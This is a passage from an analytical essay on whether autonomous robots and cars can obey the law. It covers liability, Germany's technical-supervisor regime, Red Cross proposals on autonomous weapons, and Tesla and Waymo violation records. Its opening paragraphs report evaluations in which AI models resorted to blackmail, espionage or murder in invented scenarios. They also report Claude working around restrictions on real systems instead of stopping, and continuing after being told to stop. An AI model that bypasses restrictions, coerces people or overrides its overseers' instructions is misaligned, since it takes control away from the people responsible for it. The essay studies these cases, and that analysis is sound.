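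Other tests give a model a goal and a reason to do wrong. Anthropic found that leading models took harmful actions in invented scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. These tests come fairly close to checking whether a model obeys the law when breaking the law would help it complete its task. Training has since changed the results. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic reports that its Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 onwards, no longer resort to blackmail in these tests and achieve perfect scores.

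The company's later findings suggest caution about such scores. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases in which Claude acted on real computer systems in ways it should not have, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. The perfect scores concerned blackmail and similar conduct, so these cases do not contradict them, but the cases show that good behaviour in one kind of test does not necessarily extend to another.

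None of this involved a robot, and working around a restriction on a website is not the same as breaking a traffic law, but the two problems have a similar structure. In both, a restriction blocks an agent's task, and stopping means failing at the task. A car might understand exactly what a road closure barrier meant and still treat it as an obstacle to route around.

A model can also depart from instructions for reasons many people would approve of. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude continued to raise a safety problem after a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive told it to stop. Researchers had constructed the scenario, and the Bureau notes doubts about what such tests can prove. For a manufacturer, it is still an example of an order that did not determine what the model did.

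Arkin's governor fails when it encounters something its rules leave out, but an engineer who knows its inputs can work out what it will do. A learned interpreter will probably handle many more unforeseen cases, but nobody can list the ones it will get wrong. Sermanet and colleagues warn that their constitutions are for research and not for uses that require safety guarantees. The trade-off may be worthwhile for a light, slow household robot that fetches things, especially if simple hard limits cap its speed and force regardless of the model's output. It looks much worse for a weapon, where the model's misreading of a scene could directly cause a catastrophe.

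Anthropic responded to the October cases by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The company therefore did not rely only on better interpretation.

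## The view that people and institutions must secure compliance

Anthropic's web ban restrained the model from outside. According to the fourth view, most compliance works this way, including people's. Examiners test drivers before they drive alone, police watch them, courts interpret the traffic code when its meaning is unclear, and insurers charge drivers more after a crash. Drivers comply much of the time out of conscience and habit, but they do so within these arrangements. A robot that had to secure its compliance alone would need to do more than anyone expects of a person.

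People who hold this view can accept the modest reading of the argument for necessity, since the car itself has to stop at the red light. They reject the assumption that the machine must also decide the exceptions. If somebody else decides them, the machine can obey strictly and still get its passengers home.

### Bryson on who is responsible

In an interview with Weng (2016), *How do we regulate robo-morality?*, Joanna Bryson, then a computer scientist at the University of Bath, made the moral case against holding machines responsible for their actions. She sees no problem in building machines that recognise the ethical consequences of their actions and reason about them. But she follows the Principles of Robotics drawn up for a British research council, under which the manufacturer is responsible if a product fails to meet its advertised specification, and the owner or operator is responsible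 if they use it improperly.

Bryson's main reason is moral hazard, meaning a temptation to do wrong. If people treat a robot as the culprit, its makers and operators can escape blame that belongs to them. She thinks the danger is clearest with weapons, because soldiers, commanders and governments already find it hard to divide the blame. Arkin's guilt variable sounds like an example of what she fears, but his responsibility advisor requires a named operator to accept responsibility before the robot leaves.

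She also argues that punishing a robot makes no sense. Human punishment works through suffering, such as shame and the loss of years of one's life, and she doubts that a well-designed system could suffer in that way. Designers can remove from a modular machine anything they deliberately added. Nor is it clear what a court would punish, since robots do not come in countable units as people do. (She recommends backing them up remotely so that there is never a unique copy.)

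The two categories in the British principles leave a gap. A car that meets its specification, and whose owner uses it properly, may still injure someone in a situation nobody foresaw. Bryson would close the gap by making companies that choose to employ robots liable for whatever the robots do. She calls a robot well designed if its maker will take full responsibility for its actions and governments will license it as safe. The licence matters because some corporations are richer than many countries and might accept risks that the people exposed to them would refuse.

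Built-in rules may still be necessary, and a company that must answer for its robot has good reason to include them. Bryson's argument is about who pays and who is blamed when those rules fail, and it does not settle how the robot should behave at the double line.

### Liability instead of built-in obedience

The law could also make the car's maker liable for all the harm the car causes and let the maker decide how strictly the car should obey the rules, rather than require it to obey every one.

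Suppose a car on Gerdes's street has a clear view of an empty oncoming lane. Crossing the line would save ten minutes, which the passengers value at £2, but would cause a £1 million crash once in ten million crossings. The expected damage is 10 pence per crossing, so a maker who had to pay for it would still program the car to cross. If a bend hid the oncoming lane and the risk rose to one in 100,000, the expected damage would be £10 and the maker would program the car to wait. Nobody has to write an exception into the traffic code, and the maker, who knows the car best, weighs the expected damage against the time saved.

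Lawmakers already use parts of this approach. Under a 2018 British act, the insurer of an automated vehicle compensates victims when the vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The European Union's revised product liability directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product.

But liability makes manufacturers pay for harm, and breaking a rule often causes no harm that anyone could claim damages for. A manufacturer that thinks only about expected damages treats the law much as O'Keefe and colleagues' AI henchman does, as a set of risks to manage. Liability also requires a victim who can sue and a defendant who can pay, and civilians in a war zone seldom have either the means to sue or such a defendant. It seems a sensible way to decide how cautiously a car should drive, but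 a poor way to make a weapon spare people.

### Why even angels would need laws

The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo argues in *Even Angels Need the Rules* (2016) that even if engineers built robots that always did what was morally right, those robots would still need law. Kant wrote that even a nation of devils could establish a state if they had understanding. Pagallo reverses the example, arguing that a nation of angels would also need rules in order to coordinate.

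He draws on Hart's distinction between primary and secondary rules. Primary rules, such as the rule to keep to the right, govern conduct. Secondary rules govern how primary rules are created, changed and cancelled. Hart also counted rules about who decides whether somebody has broken a primary rule as secondary.

At five in the morning on 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Neither side is morally better, but even a virtuous driver could not have safely switched alone. Somebody had to have the authority to choose the date. Robots with perfect morals would also have disputes. Two delivery robots may reach a junction together, and each may calculate from slightly different measurements that it arrived first. Both would accept a ruling, but neither has the authority to make one that binds the other.

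Pagallo adds that moral and legal judgments often depend on different things. A robot with perfect intentions could still leave its owner liable, because strict liability applies regardless of fault. Criminal law has the opposite problem, because courts may not punish conduct that no statute has made a crime, so only a legislature can close gaps in the law. His example is Vital, a program that a venture capital firm appointed to its board in 2014. If such a program's bad advice led to a fraudulent bankruptcy, the human directors might have been merely careless, in which case nobody could be convicted of the fraud.

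This argument is strong against the idea that good programming could replace legal institutions, but weaker against self-enforcement itself, because a robot could apply the primary rules to itself and download the new ones when parliament changes them.

Legislators who want to write good primary rules face what Pagallo calls a deadlock. Strict liability makes people cautious about testing robots in public. Without tests there are few data on how often robots cause harm, and without data insurers cannot set premiums or lawmakers judge which rules they need. Japan's answer was the *Tokku*, a special zone in which the authorities relax some laws so that researchers can try robots among ordinary people. The cabinet office approved the first, covering Fukuoka prefecture and the city of Kitakyushu, in November 2003. The zones have dealt with different laws:

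| Zone and year | Law at issue |
|---|---|
| Fukuoka, 2003 | Road traffic |
| Kansai, 2005 | Radio |
| Kyoto, 2008 | Privacy |
| Tsukuba, 2011 | Safety governance and tax |
| Sagami, 2013 | Road traffic on highways |

The test zones help identify rules that obstruct useful robots for no good reason, but they provide weaker evidence about compliance. A robot that behaves well where the authorities have suspended a rule has not shown that it can follow that rule, and residents of a test zone may be more patient with a stationary machine than commuters elsewhere.

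### What Germany requires of the vehicle

Germany's Act on Autonomous Driving, which took effect in July 2021, sets out in law how tasks are divided between machine and supervisor. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, describe it as the first national framework for level four vehicles, which can drive themselves within set limits and bring themselves to safety. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) contains the government's draft and its official reasons, and the *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021), also from the Bundestag, contains the amendments that parliament adopted.

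A vehicle may drive without a driver only if it has a technical licence and stays inside an operating area that the authorities have approved. By itself, and without constant human monitoring, it must be able to:

- perform the whole driving task within that area;
- comply with the traffic rules that apply to driving;
- avoid and reduce harm, giving human life the highest priority and never weighing people by characteristics such as age or sex;
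- recognise the limits of its own system;
- put itself into a minimal-risk condition when it reaches those limits, develops a relevant fault or loses its radio link.

The final text defines the minimal-risk condition as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. The government's draft did not include a standstill in the definition, and it mentioned the safety of other road users but not of the passengers. Parliament's transport committee added both.

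Under the Act, authorities can keep a car out of places where it cannot follow the rules. If it cannot manage ungated level crossings, for example, they can leave these out of its operating area. The drafters accepted that some traffic rules may not suit machines at all, because they are too complex or require communication with other people. This is a practical reply to the sceptics, since a car does not need to be able to follow the whole traffic code if it never goes where the difficult parts apply. The approach works less well for parked vans, which can turn up anywhere, than for railway crossings, which can be mapped.

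The Act also answers McLachlan and colleagues' question about seat belts. It requires the keeper (the person or company that runs the vehicle) to make arrangements for passengers to wear them, because the drafters saw no sign that vehicles could yet check whether passengers were belted.

### What the supervisor may authorise

The official reasons describe a street almost exactly like Gerdes's, where human drivers go around the obstacle one after another after checking for oncoming traffic. The drafters did not expect autonomous vehicles to handle every such case at first, particularly when the solution appears to break the rules.

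They therefore created the technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the driving function and release manoeuvres from a distance. When the car can go on only by breaking traffic law, the procedure is as follows:

1. The vehicle puts itself into a minimal-risk condition.
2. It proposes one or more manoeuvres to the supervisor and sends data about the situation.
3. The supervisor assesses the proposal, and must release it if the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre would not endanger road safety.
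4. The vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself.

Under the German Act, the supervisor can sometimes prescribe a manoeuvre instead. The vehicle must then check whether the manoeuvre would endanger anyone and, if so, refuse it and stay in or enter the minimal-risk condition. So the supervisor can lift the ban on crossing the line but cannot make the car drive into an oncoming lorry. Arkin's design, by contrast, has a two-person override that lets people force an attack the machine has refused.

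Other examples in the official reasons are using the wrong side of the road to pass a crashed vehicle, driving through a traffic light that is stuck on red, and continuing slowly to a lay-by to let passengers out somewhere better than the hard shoulder. Disturbances that arise suddenly while the vehicle is moving are excluded, and the vehicle has to deal with those alone.

The legal effect of a release is not entirely clear. In one passage, the drafters write that the supervisor releases, as permissible in the particular situation, a manoeuvre that would violate rules in the abstract. This could mean that the supervisor grants an exemption, or only that the supervisor recognises that the rule never forbade the manoeuvre in those circumstances. The second reading fits better with another passage, where the drafters describe the rules as only apparently broken. The difference would matter to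 a supervisor who approved a crossing that a court later found unjustified.

Under this procedure, the car no longer has to choose between getting stuck and breaking the law on its own judgement. It can treat the solid line as absolute because the supervisor can authorise it to cross. But this means it depends on the supervisor in exactly the cases where the Catch-22 arises. The supervisor must decide from what the car's sensors show whether the oncoming lane is clear enough. The government's draft required the supervisor to release a manoeuvre once the data allowed a judgement, without expressly requiring that the manoeuvre be safe. In parliament, the committee added the duty to assess the manoeuvre and the condition that it be safe.

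The car must also make some judgements itself. It has to detect that the only way forward would be a breach, or it will never request human input. If it mistakes a solid line for a broken one, it will drive across. It also has to determine which stopping place is safest and whether a prescribed manoeuvre would endanger anyone, and both "safest" and "endanger" are hard to program.

Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, objects to a requirement that a vehicle that has stopped in a minimal-risk condition be removed from the road immediately. It wants the authorities to interpret the requirement in line with the rules for conventional vehicles. The objection is understandable, but so is the requirement, since the stopped vehicle may obstruct other drivers.

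### Who gets the ticket

The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, in *German and European Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024), stresses that under German law the supervisor is not a substitute driver and need not watch the vehicle constantly. The supervisor is responsible for the releases, and the keeper is generally liable for the supervisor's mistakes and for damage that the vehicle causes. The authorities can also revoke the vehicle's licence or the approval of its operating area, and the revocation stays in force during an appeal.

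Records make this easier to enforce. According to the Library of Congress (2021), the keeper must store the vehicle's position, when its driving function was on, and how many manoeuvres the supervisor authorised and when. The authorities could therefore, in principle, count how often German vehicles encounter the Catch-22. The committee also gave people with a legal claim after a crash a right to the relevant data.

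Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 holds the company mainly responsible for how an automated vehicle drives. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally. The Act defines "legally" as with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so it does not require a guarantee of compliance. The regulator can order an authorised company to correct a fault, fine it or withdraw the authorisation. A person in the car who is ready to take over when asked is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drove itself. If nobody in the car has that role, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

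For years, police in California could not cite anyone for a traffic violation by a driverless car. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn and could only report it to the company. Under a 2024 law that took effect in July 2026, officers can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice carries no fine, but if a company's cars keep breaking the law, the department can restrict or suspend its permit, which could take its whole fleet off the road.

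International rules mostly leave punishment to each country. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Under an amendment in force since July 2022, an automated driving system satisfies this requirement if it complies with the relevant technical rules and with national law on its operation. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, requires the system, while active, to follow the traffic rules of the country it is in.

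| Rules | What they ask about traffic law | Who answers for a driving offence |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Compliance by the vehicle itself; a supervisor may release exceptions | Supervisor for releases, keeper for damage; authorities may revoke approval |
| Great Britain | An acceptably low risk of infractions | Authorised company, through regulatory penalties |
| California | Compliance, except where safety requires otherwise | Manufacturer, through notices and its permit |
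| UN vehicle rules | Compliance with the local traffic code | Left to national law |

As Bryson wanted, none of these systems treats the car as the offender. They all still require programmed compliance on the road, while institutions check it, make up for some of its gaps and punish a company when it fails.

### The Red Cross on weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross applies similar reasoning to war and reaches a stricter conclusion. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025 and reissued in March 2026, covers weapons that, once activated, select targets and apply force without further human intervention. They include mines and some systems that shoot down incoming missiles. The person who activates such a weapon does not choose the specific target and probably will not know exactly when or where the weapon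 will strike.

The argument begins with the claim that only people can owe duties under humanitarian law. States and armed groups are abstractions, so they can apply the law only through human decisions, and some duties apply expressly to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Machines may carry out technical tasks, but a person must judge whether an attack is lawful.

With an autonomous weapon, a person's last chance to make that judgement is when they activate it. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that began when somebody switched the weapon on, much as some of the rules on mines apply from the moment a soldier lays one. The commander has to assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, throughout the area and time in which it is active, and allow for foreseeable changes. The commander can do this only if tight limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

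If a ship's gun can fire only at objects approaching at the speed of a missile, for twenty minutes, in an empty stretch of sea, an officer can plausibly judge all its possible strikes beforehand. No officer can do the same for a drone that searches a town for armed men for six hours, because a fighter who is a lawful target at noon may be wounded or surrendering at three o'clock.

The ICRC therefore proposes banning autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain, which would include those that keep learning after activation. It would also ban those designed or used to target people. All other autonomous weapons would face limits on their targets and on the duration, area and scale of their use, and could be used only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. People would have to supervise them and be able to intervene in time. Much current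 practice is already close to this, since armies typically use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, and almost all of them have an operator who supervises them and can intervene.

The premise that duties bind people seems right, but it doesn't prove that people and institutions must secure compliance, because a person can fulfil a duty through a machine. If a governor like Arkin's worked, a commander might rely on it to rule out unlawful strikes. The conclusion depends mainly on the claim that nobody can yet trust a machine to notice the changes that matter, which is the sceptics' argument about distinction.

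The standard is also strict. The ICRC wants commanders to ensure that every possible strike will comply, whereas Additional Protocol I requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify their targets. A soldier who fires a long-range missile at a barracks cannot rule out that a school group will be visiting when it lands. The ICRC could reply that the missile at least goes where someone sent it, whereas a commander using an autonomous weapon is unsure what it will hit as well as who will be there.

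### Where the negotiations stand

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. A group of experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will then decide whether it should be binding.

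The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers AI weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", so the final text calls on states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate.

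The title of an October post on the Red Cross's law blog, *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026), had expressed the fourth view. The Geneva conference exposed the weak point in that view, which is that states may not set those limits either. German road authorities can refuse to license a car that breaks the rules, but no authority has that power over another country's weapons. Existing humanitarian law still applies and requires governments to review new weapons, but each government reviews its own.

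### Too fast, too many or out of contact

The most serious objection to human supervision is that it may fail when it is most needed, most clearly when events happen too fast. No supervisor can react in time when a child runs in front of a car, and the German drafters conceded this by leaving sudden disturbances to the vehicle. People can still exercise control in advance by testing the car and limiting where it may drive, but compliance at the decisive moment is then programmed, with all the difficulties that involves.

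A person who is formally in charge may add little. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the computer of an American Patriot missile battery wrongly classified a British Tornado aircraft as an enemy missile. The crew had very little time to decide and launched, killing both airmen. A human made the final decision but relied on the machine's classification. A supervisor who sees the road only through the car's own data is in a similar position, although if the car is stationary, the supervisor has time to ask for another camera view.

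Numbers create a different problem. The German Act allows one supervisor to cover several vehicles, provided that the supervisor can still perform every duty. Suppose each vehicle needs a release once every ten hours on average, and each release takes about two minutes. A supervisor can then handle 30 requests an hour. If requests arrive at random and their lengths vary in the usual way, queueing theory gives the average wait before the supervisor begins as

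wait = (λ / μ) / (μ − λ)

where λ is the number of requests per hour and μ the number that the supervisor can handle. With 100 vehicles, λ is 10 and the average wait is one minute. With 250 vehicles it is ten minutes, and with 300 the queue grows without limit. A company that wants to save on staff will be tempted towards the upper end of that range, where the supervisor is also under the most pressure to approve requests without looking closely.

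Even 100 vehicles are manageable only if their problems arise independently. A power cut that disables the traffic lights could make them all request help at once and give one person more than three hours' work. Waymo's taxis had this problem when San Francisco lost power in December 2025. Regulators could require operators to keep reserve staff, as they do for other emergencies, or let the cars decide more of the simple cases themselves. The second option is cheaper but brings back the problem that supervision was supposed to remove.

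Loss of contact is easier to handle on the road, where the German rule requires the car to stop. The car may block a lane, but it does not break traffic rules without human approval. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a weapon that loses contact may already be close to its target. The ICRC's proposed rules would require the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself where necessary. That would keep people in control but sacrifice the mission, and an army whose enemy is jamming its radio links has the strongest military reason to reject the requirement.

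## Whether strict obedience leaves a robot able to operate

How serious the Catch-22 is depends on how often real robots face it. The parked car on Gerdes's street is only an example, but self-driving cars have used public roads since 2009, and regulators now have records of many cases where the cars stalled or broke the law. Nearly all of this evidence comes from cars because few other robots work among the public under such detailed rules.

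When a car goes wrong in one of these ways, the cause may be its rule, its perception or its planning. The rule is the cause if the car had the facts right and did what its makers told it to do, but the result was still bad. Perception is the cause if the car misread its surroundings, for example by mistaking a red light for a green one. Planning is the cause if the car had a sound rule and the right facts but chose a poor move. Better cameras or a better planner can fix the last two faults without anyone relaxing the law, so the car's makers have to choose between obedience and usefulness only when the rule is bad.

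### The car at the four-way stop

At an American four-way stop, every driver must stop, and whoever arrived first goes first. In a 2009 test, one of Google's cars got stuck at one because its software waited for the other drivers to stop completely and let it go, but they kept inching forward. *Crashes not the fault of the driverless car, says Google*, The Irish Times' reprint of a 2015 New York Times report, presents this as a case of a car following the letter of the law among people who did not.

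That seems only half right. Traffic codes require drivers to stop and to give way to anyone who arrived earlier, but they do not generally require them to wait until everyone else is motionless. Google's engineers had apparently added that condition themselves, and it is hard to meet in traffic. If each of three other drivers is independently still half the time, all three are still at once only an eighth of the time, and each such moment must last long enough for the car to pull away.

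The fault was therefore mostly in the planning, and Google could fix it without making its cars break the law. By 2015 the cars stopped at the line, then crept forward to claim their turn while checking for signs that other drivers would let them go.

Another careful car needed human help to merge near Washington. Raj Rajkumar, who co-directed a self-driving laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, was giving members of Congress rides in a driverless Cadillac. According to Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, the car had to join a motorway and cross three lanes within 150 yards, which takes about six seconds at 50 miles per hour. It detected the surrounding traffic but could not count on anyone to make room, and the human minder took over. No law forbade the manoeuvre. Keeping to the speed limit among faster cars may have made a gap harder to find, but the Cadillac's main problem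 was that it could not predict how other drivers would respond to it.

### What the 2015 crash rates could show

By 2015 engineers were openly arguing about whether self-driving cars should obey every rule. Google's cars had originally stopped fully at every stop sign, braked at minor threats and never crossed a double yellow line, according to Fortune (2015). Human drivers had rear-ended them in 12 of their 16 minor crashes. Chris Urmson, who led the project, called the cars "a little more cautious than they need to be", and Google began making them drive more like people. Rajkumar described "a constant debate" in his group, which had decided to stick to the speed limit.

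In December of that year, Claims Journal reported that self-driving cars crashed twice as often as ordinary ones, and gave as the reason that they obeyed the law without exception. The figure came from the University of Michigan. Schoettle and Sivak (2015), in *A Preliminary Analysis of Real-World Crashes Involving Self-Driving Vehicles*, counted 11 crashes in about 1.2 million miles of autonomous driving, nearly all of it by Google. None was the self-driving car's fault. Google then commissioned a second analysis from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (2016), which compared only the self-driving crashes serious enough that one would expect somebody to report them. The result depended heavily on what each side counted:

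| What the comparison counts | Self-driving cars, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Every self-driving crash; police-reported human crashes | 9.1 | 1.9 |
| Every self-driving crash; human crashes including an estimate of unreported ones | 9.1 | 4.1 |
| Only the more serious self-driving crashes; human crashes including an estimate of unreported ones | 3.2 | 4.2 |

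California required companies to report every crash of a self-driving car, however slight, while human drivers often don't report minor crashes. The claim of a doubled rate comes from the middle row. The 95 percent confidence interval for self-driving cars, 4.5 to 16.3, overlaps with the interval for human drivers, 3.5 to 4.7, so Schoettle and Sivak could not rule out that self-driving cars crashed less. The more favorable figure in the last row is based on about four crashes, and the Virginia Tech researchers also said the uncertainty was too great for a confident conclusion.

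The middle row has another bias. The human rate counts crashes, not the cars in them, so a collision between two ordinary cars counts once against the mileage of both, while a collision with a Google car counts in full against Google's mileage alone. About 68 percent of ordinary crashes involve another motor vehicle. If that share also holds for unreported crashes, the average human-driven car is in about seven crashes per million miles, and counting this way removes more than half of the gap.

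Even a firmly established difference would not have shown that obedience caused it. Eight of the 11 crashes (73 percent) were rear-end collisions, compared with 48 percent of ordinary collisions between vehicles, and in eight the self-driving car was stationary or moving at no more than 5 miles per hour. This is consistent with the car surprising the driver behind. But Schoettle's explanation was that the cars reacted faster than people and slowed down where a person might not, such as when a pedestrian stood near the kerb, and the law seldom requires that much caution.

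In a crash that August, the Google car had slowed for a pedestrian when the employee at the wheel braked as well, and another car hit it from behind. Google said its software might have braked less hard if the employee had not intervened. The Google car that police stopped for holding up traffic was not slowed by obeying the speed limit either, since it was driving well below it. The head of the local traffic unit suggested pulling over to let the queue pass, which is legal.

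The crash rates of 2015 are poor evidence that a car has to break the law to be safe, because they don't come from a proper test, which would run the same cars on the same roads with a strict setting and a lax one and count the crashes. The debate also raised a harder question, which Schoettle put to Claims Journal, about how far engineers should let a car depart from the law once they allow it to do so at all.

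### A rolling stop with seven conditions

Tesla had an answer to Schoettle's question in 2020, at least for stop signs, and it was 5.6 miles per hour. On 20 October of that year the company released an update to Full Self-Driving Beta, a system that steers and brakes but requires an attentive driver, so the cars that use it are not autonomous robots in the full sense. The update let a car roll through an all-way stop without coming to a halt. Tesla described the design to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). The car would roll through only if all of these conditions held:

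1. The owner had switched the function on.
2. The junction was an all-way stop.
3. The car was travelling below 5.6 miles per hour.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. It had sufficient visibility on the approach.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

If any condition failed, the car stopped completely. NHTSA met Tesla twice in January 2022 to discuss the function, and on 20 January, the day after the second meeting, Tesla decided to disable it. Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles and removed the function with a software update. It knew of no crash or injury that the function had caused.

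The rule was plainly the cause here. Tesla's engineers had written an exception into it, and the cars applied the exception as designed. The engineers had taken some care, since the exception requires much the same checks that a considerate driver makes before rolling through a stop sign. Its weakness is that it depends on what the car has "detected". A full stop gives a driver time to notice a cyclist missed at first glance, and a car that skips the stop because it has seen nobody loses that chance to catch what it may have missed.

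The cars could also have operated without the exception. A full stop delays a car by only a few seconds, whereas the car on Gerdes's street may be stuck for hours. Tesla was offering its customers a more natural ride, which is a much weaker reason to break a law. The recall also suggests that an American manufacturer may have to remove a feature that deliberately breaks the law, even if nobody has been hurt.

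### Red lights and oncoming lanes

Later versions of the Tesla system broke rules, apparently unintentionally. In February 2023 Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles that had the Beta software. Fortune (2023) reported that, among other faults, the vehicles could drive straight from a turn-only lane, fail to stop completely, or exceed the speed limit.

On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry that covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. Its opening document, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents, which include 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries but no deaths. The reports fall mainly into these groups, and some belong to more than one:

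| Alleged violation | Complaints | Crash reports filed under a federal order | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going through a red light, or not staying stopped at one | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an oncoming lane, or trying to turn into a road the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight on from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some of the cars crossed double yellow lines, as the car on Gerdes's street would have to, but they were driving straight ahead and showed no sign of passing an obstruction. These were errors, though it is less clear what kind. Several of the red-light incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since made a correction. That suggests the cause was something about the signals or the map there rather than a general tendency to run red lights. But in at least some of the crashes, the car appears to have stopped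 completely and then driven on while the light was still red. It may have misread the light, or read it correctly and made the wrong decision.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for information that would show whether the violations came from errors in perception or in planning. *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter sent on 3 December, requested a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla was to state what the software took each signal and lane marking to be, whether it was right, whether that reading conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do next. The inquiry was still open in spring 2026, when Electrek, a trade publication, reported on a separate federal investigation of the same system.

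A car may also learn to break traffic law. Tesla's recent software relies on neural networks trained on recordings of human driving, and these networks may copy the drivers' offences. Nobody has shown that this happened in the incidents under investigation. If it did, the regulator would have no list of seven conditions to read.

### San Francisco without traffic lights

Waymo, the taxi company that grew out of Google's project, runs cars with nobody at the wheel, so its record bears more directly on autonomous robots. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. A junction with dark lights effectively becomes a four-way stop, the kind that had held up Google's test car 16 years earlier.

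Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them on the day of the outage. But the company had also designed the cars to ask a person for confirmation in some cases. The outage produced so many requests at once that the staff fell behind, and cars waited in the road for an answer.

At a city hearing in March, officials cited nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes during the December power outage (Wang, 2026, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*). Staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, reported that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Some taxis also blocked other taxis. Stanford CIS, a law and technology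 centre, pointed out that such a jam may be hard to clear if the company's remote staff handle each car separately, because one may have to move before another can.

Waymo was slow to release the number of stalled cars. In January its representative declined to give it to California's regulators, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo cautioned in a later filing that it is not always possible to tell whether a stopped car needed the help it received. The 1,600 stoppages are therefore an upper limit on how often cars were stuck because they lacked an answer.

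The cars' planning included a step that depended on a person, and there were too few people. The rule was not at fault, since the cars obeyed it thousands of times. Perception does not seem to have been the main problem either, because a car that requests confirmation at a dark light has presumably detected that the light is dark. Asking a human is usually the most cautious of the three ways out of the Catch-22, but it failed here. It also did not keep the cars within the rules, since a driver who holds up an ambulance for 40 minutes is breaking the law in most places, whatever the reason for stopping.

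Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This moves some decisions from staff to the car, though it relaxes no traffic law. Whether that is wise depends on how often staff used to correct the car. If they rarely did, the checks added very little safety and a lot of delay. If they often did, the car will now make some of those mistakes by itself. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argued instead in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that governments need to regulate how such companies use remote assistance.

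### Driving past school buses

In the same month, Waymo was dealing with the opposite fault. American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the lights stop flashing, but Waymo's taxis sometimes did not. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October 2025 after an incident in Georgia, and the school district in Austin, Texas, later counted 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

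Waymo updated the software between 5 and 17 November, but school officials in Austin pointed to at least three more passings after that (The Washington Times, 2025). The district wanted the taxis kept away from schools while children were arriving and leaving. On 10 December, Waymo filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Another incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 led to an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates the causes of transport accidents.

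NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then drove on before it had switched off its lights or folded away its stop arm. The cars had responded to the bus, which points to a problem with planning more than with perception. Waymo also mentions features designed to keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles. If such a feature made the cars pull away, the duty to get out of the way overrode the duty to stay stopped. That would be the kind of conflict between rules that the sceptics describe, but investigators have yet to establish that this is what happened.

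Strict obedience here would have delayed a car by a minute while it waited for the school bus, after which it could have continued its journey. The case fits poorly with the simple version of the Catch-22 because, within a few weeks, Waymo's cars were both too hesitant at dark traffic lights and too eager to move off beside school buses. A single setting for how cautiously the cars drove could not have fixed both faults, since changing it in either direction would have corrected one and made the other worse. Waymo had to correct each behaviour separately.

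### Violations per mile

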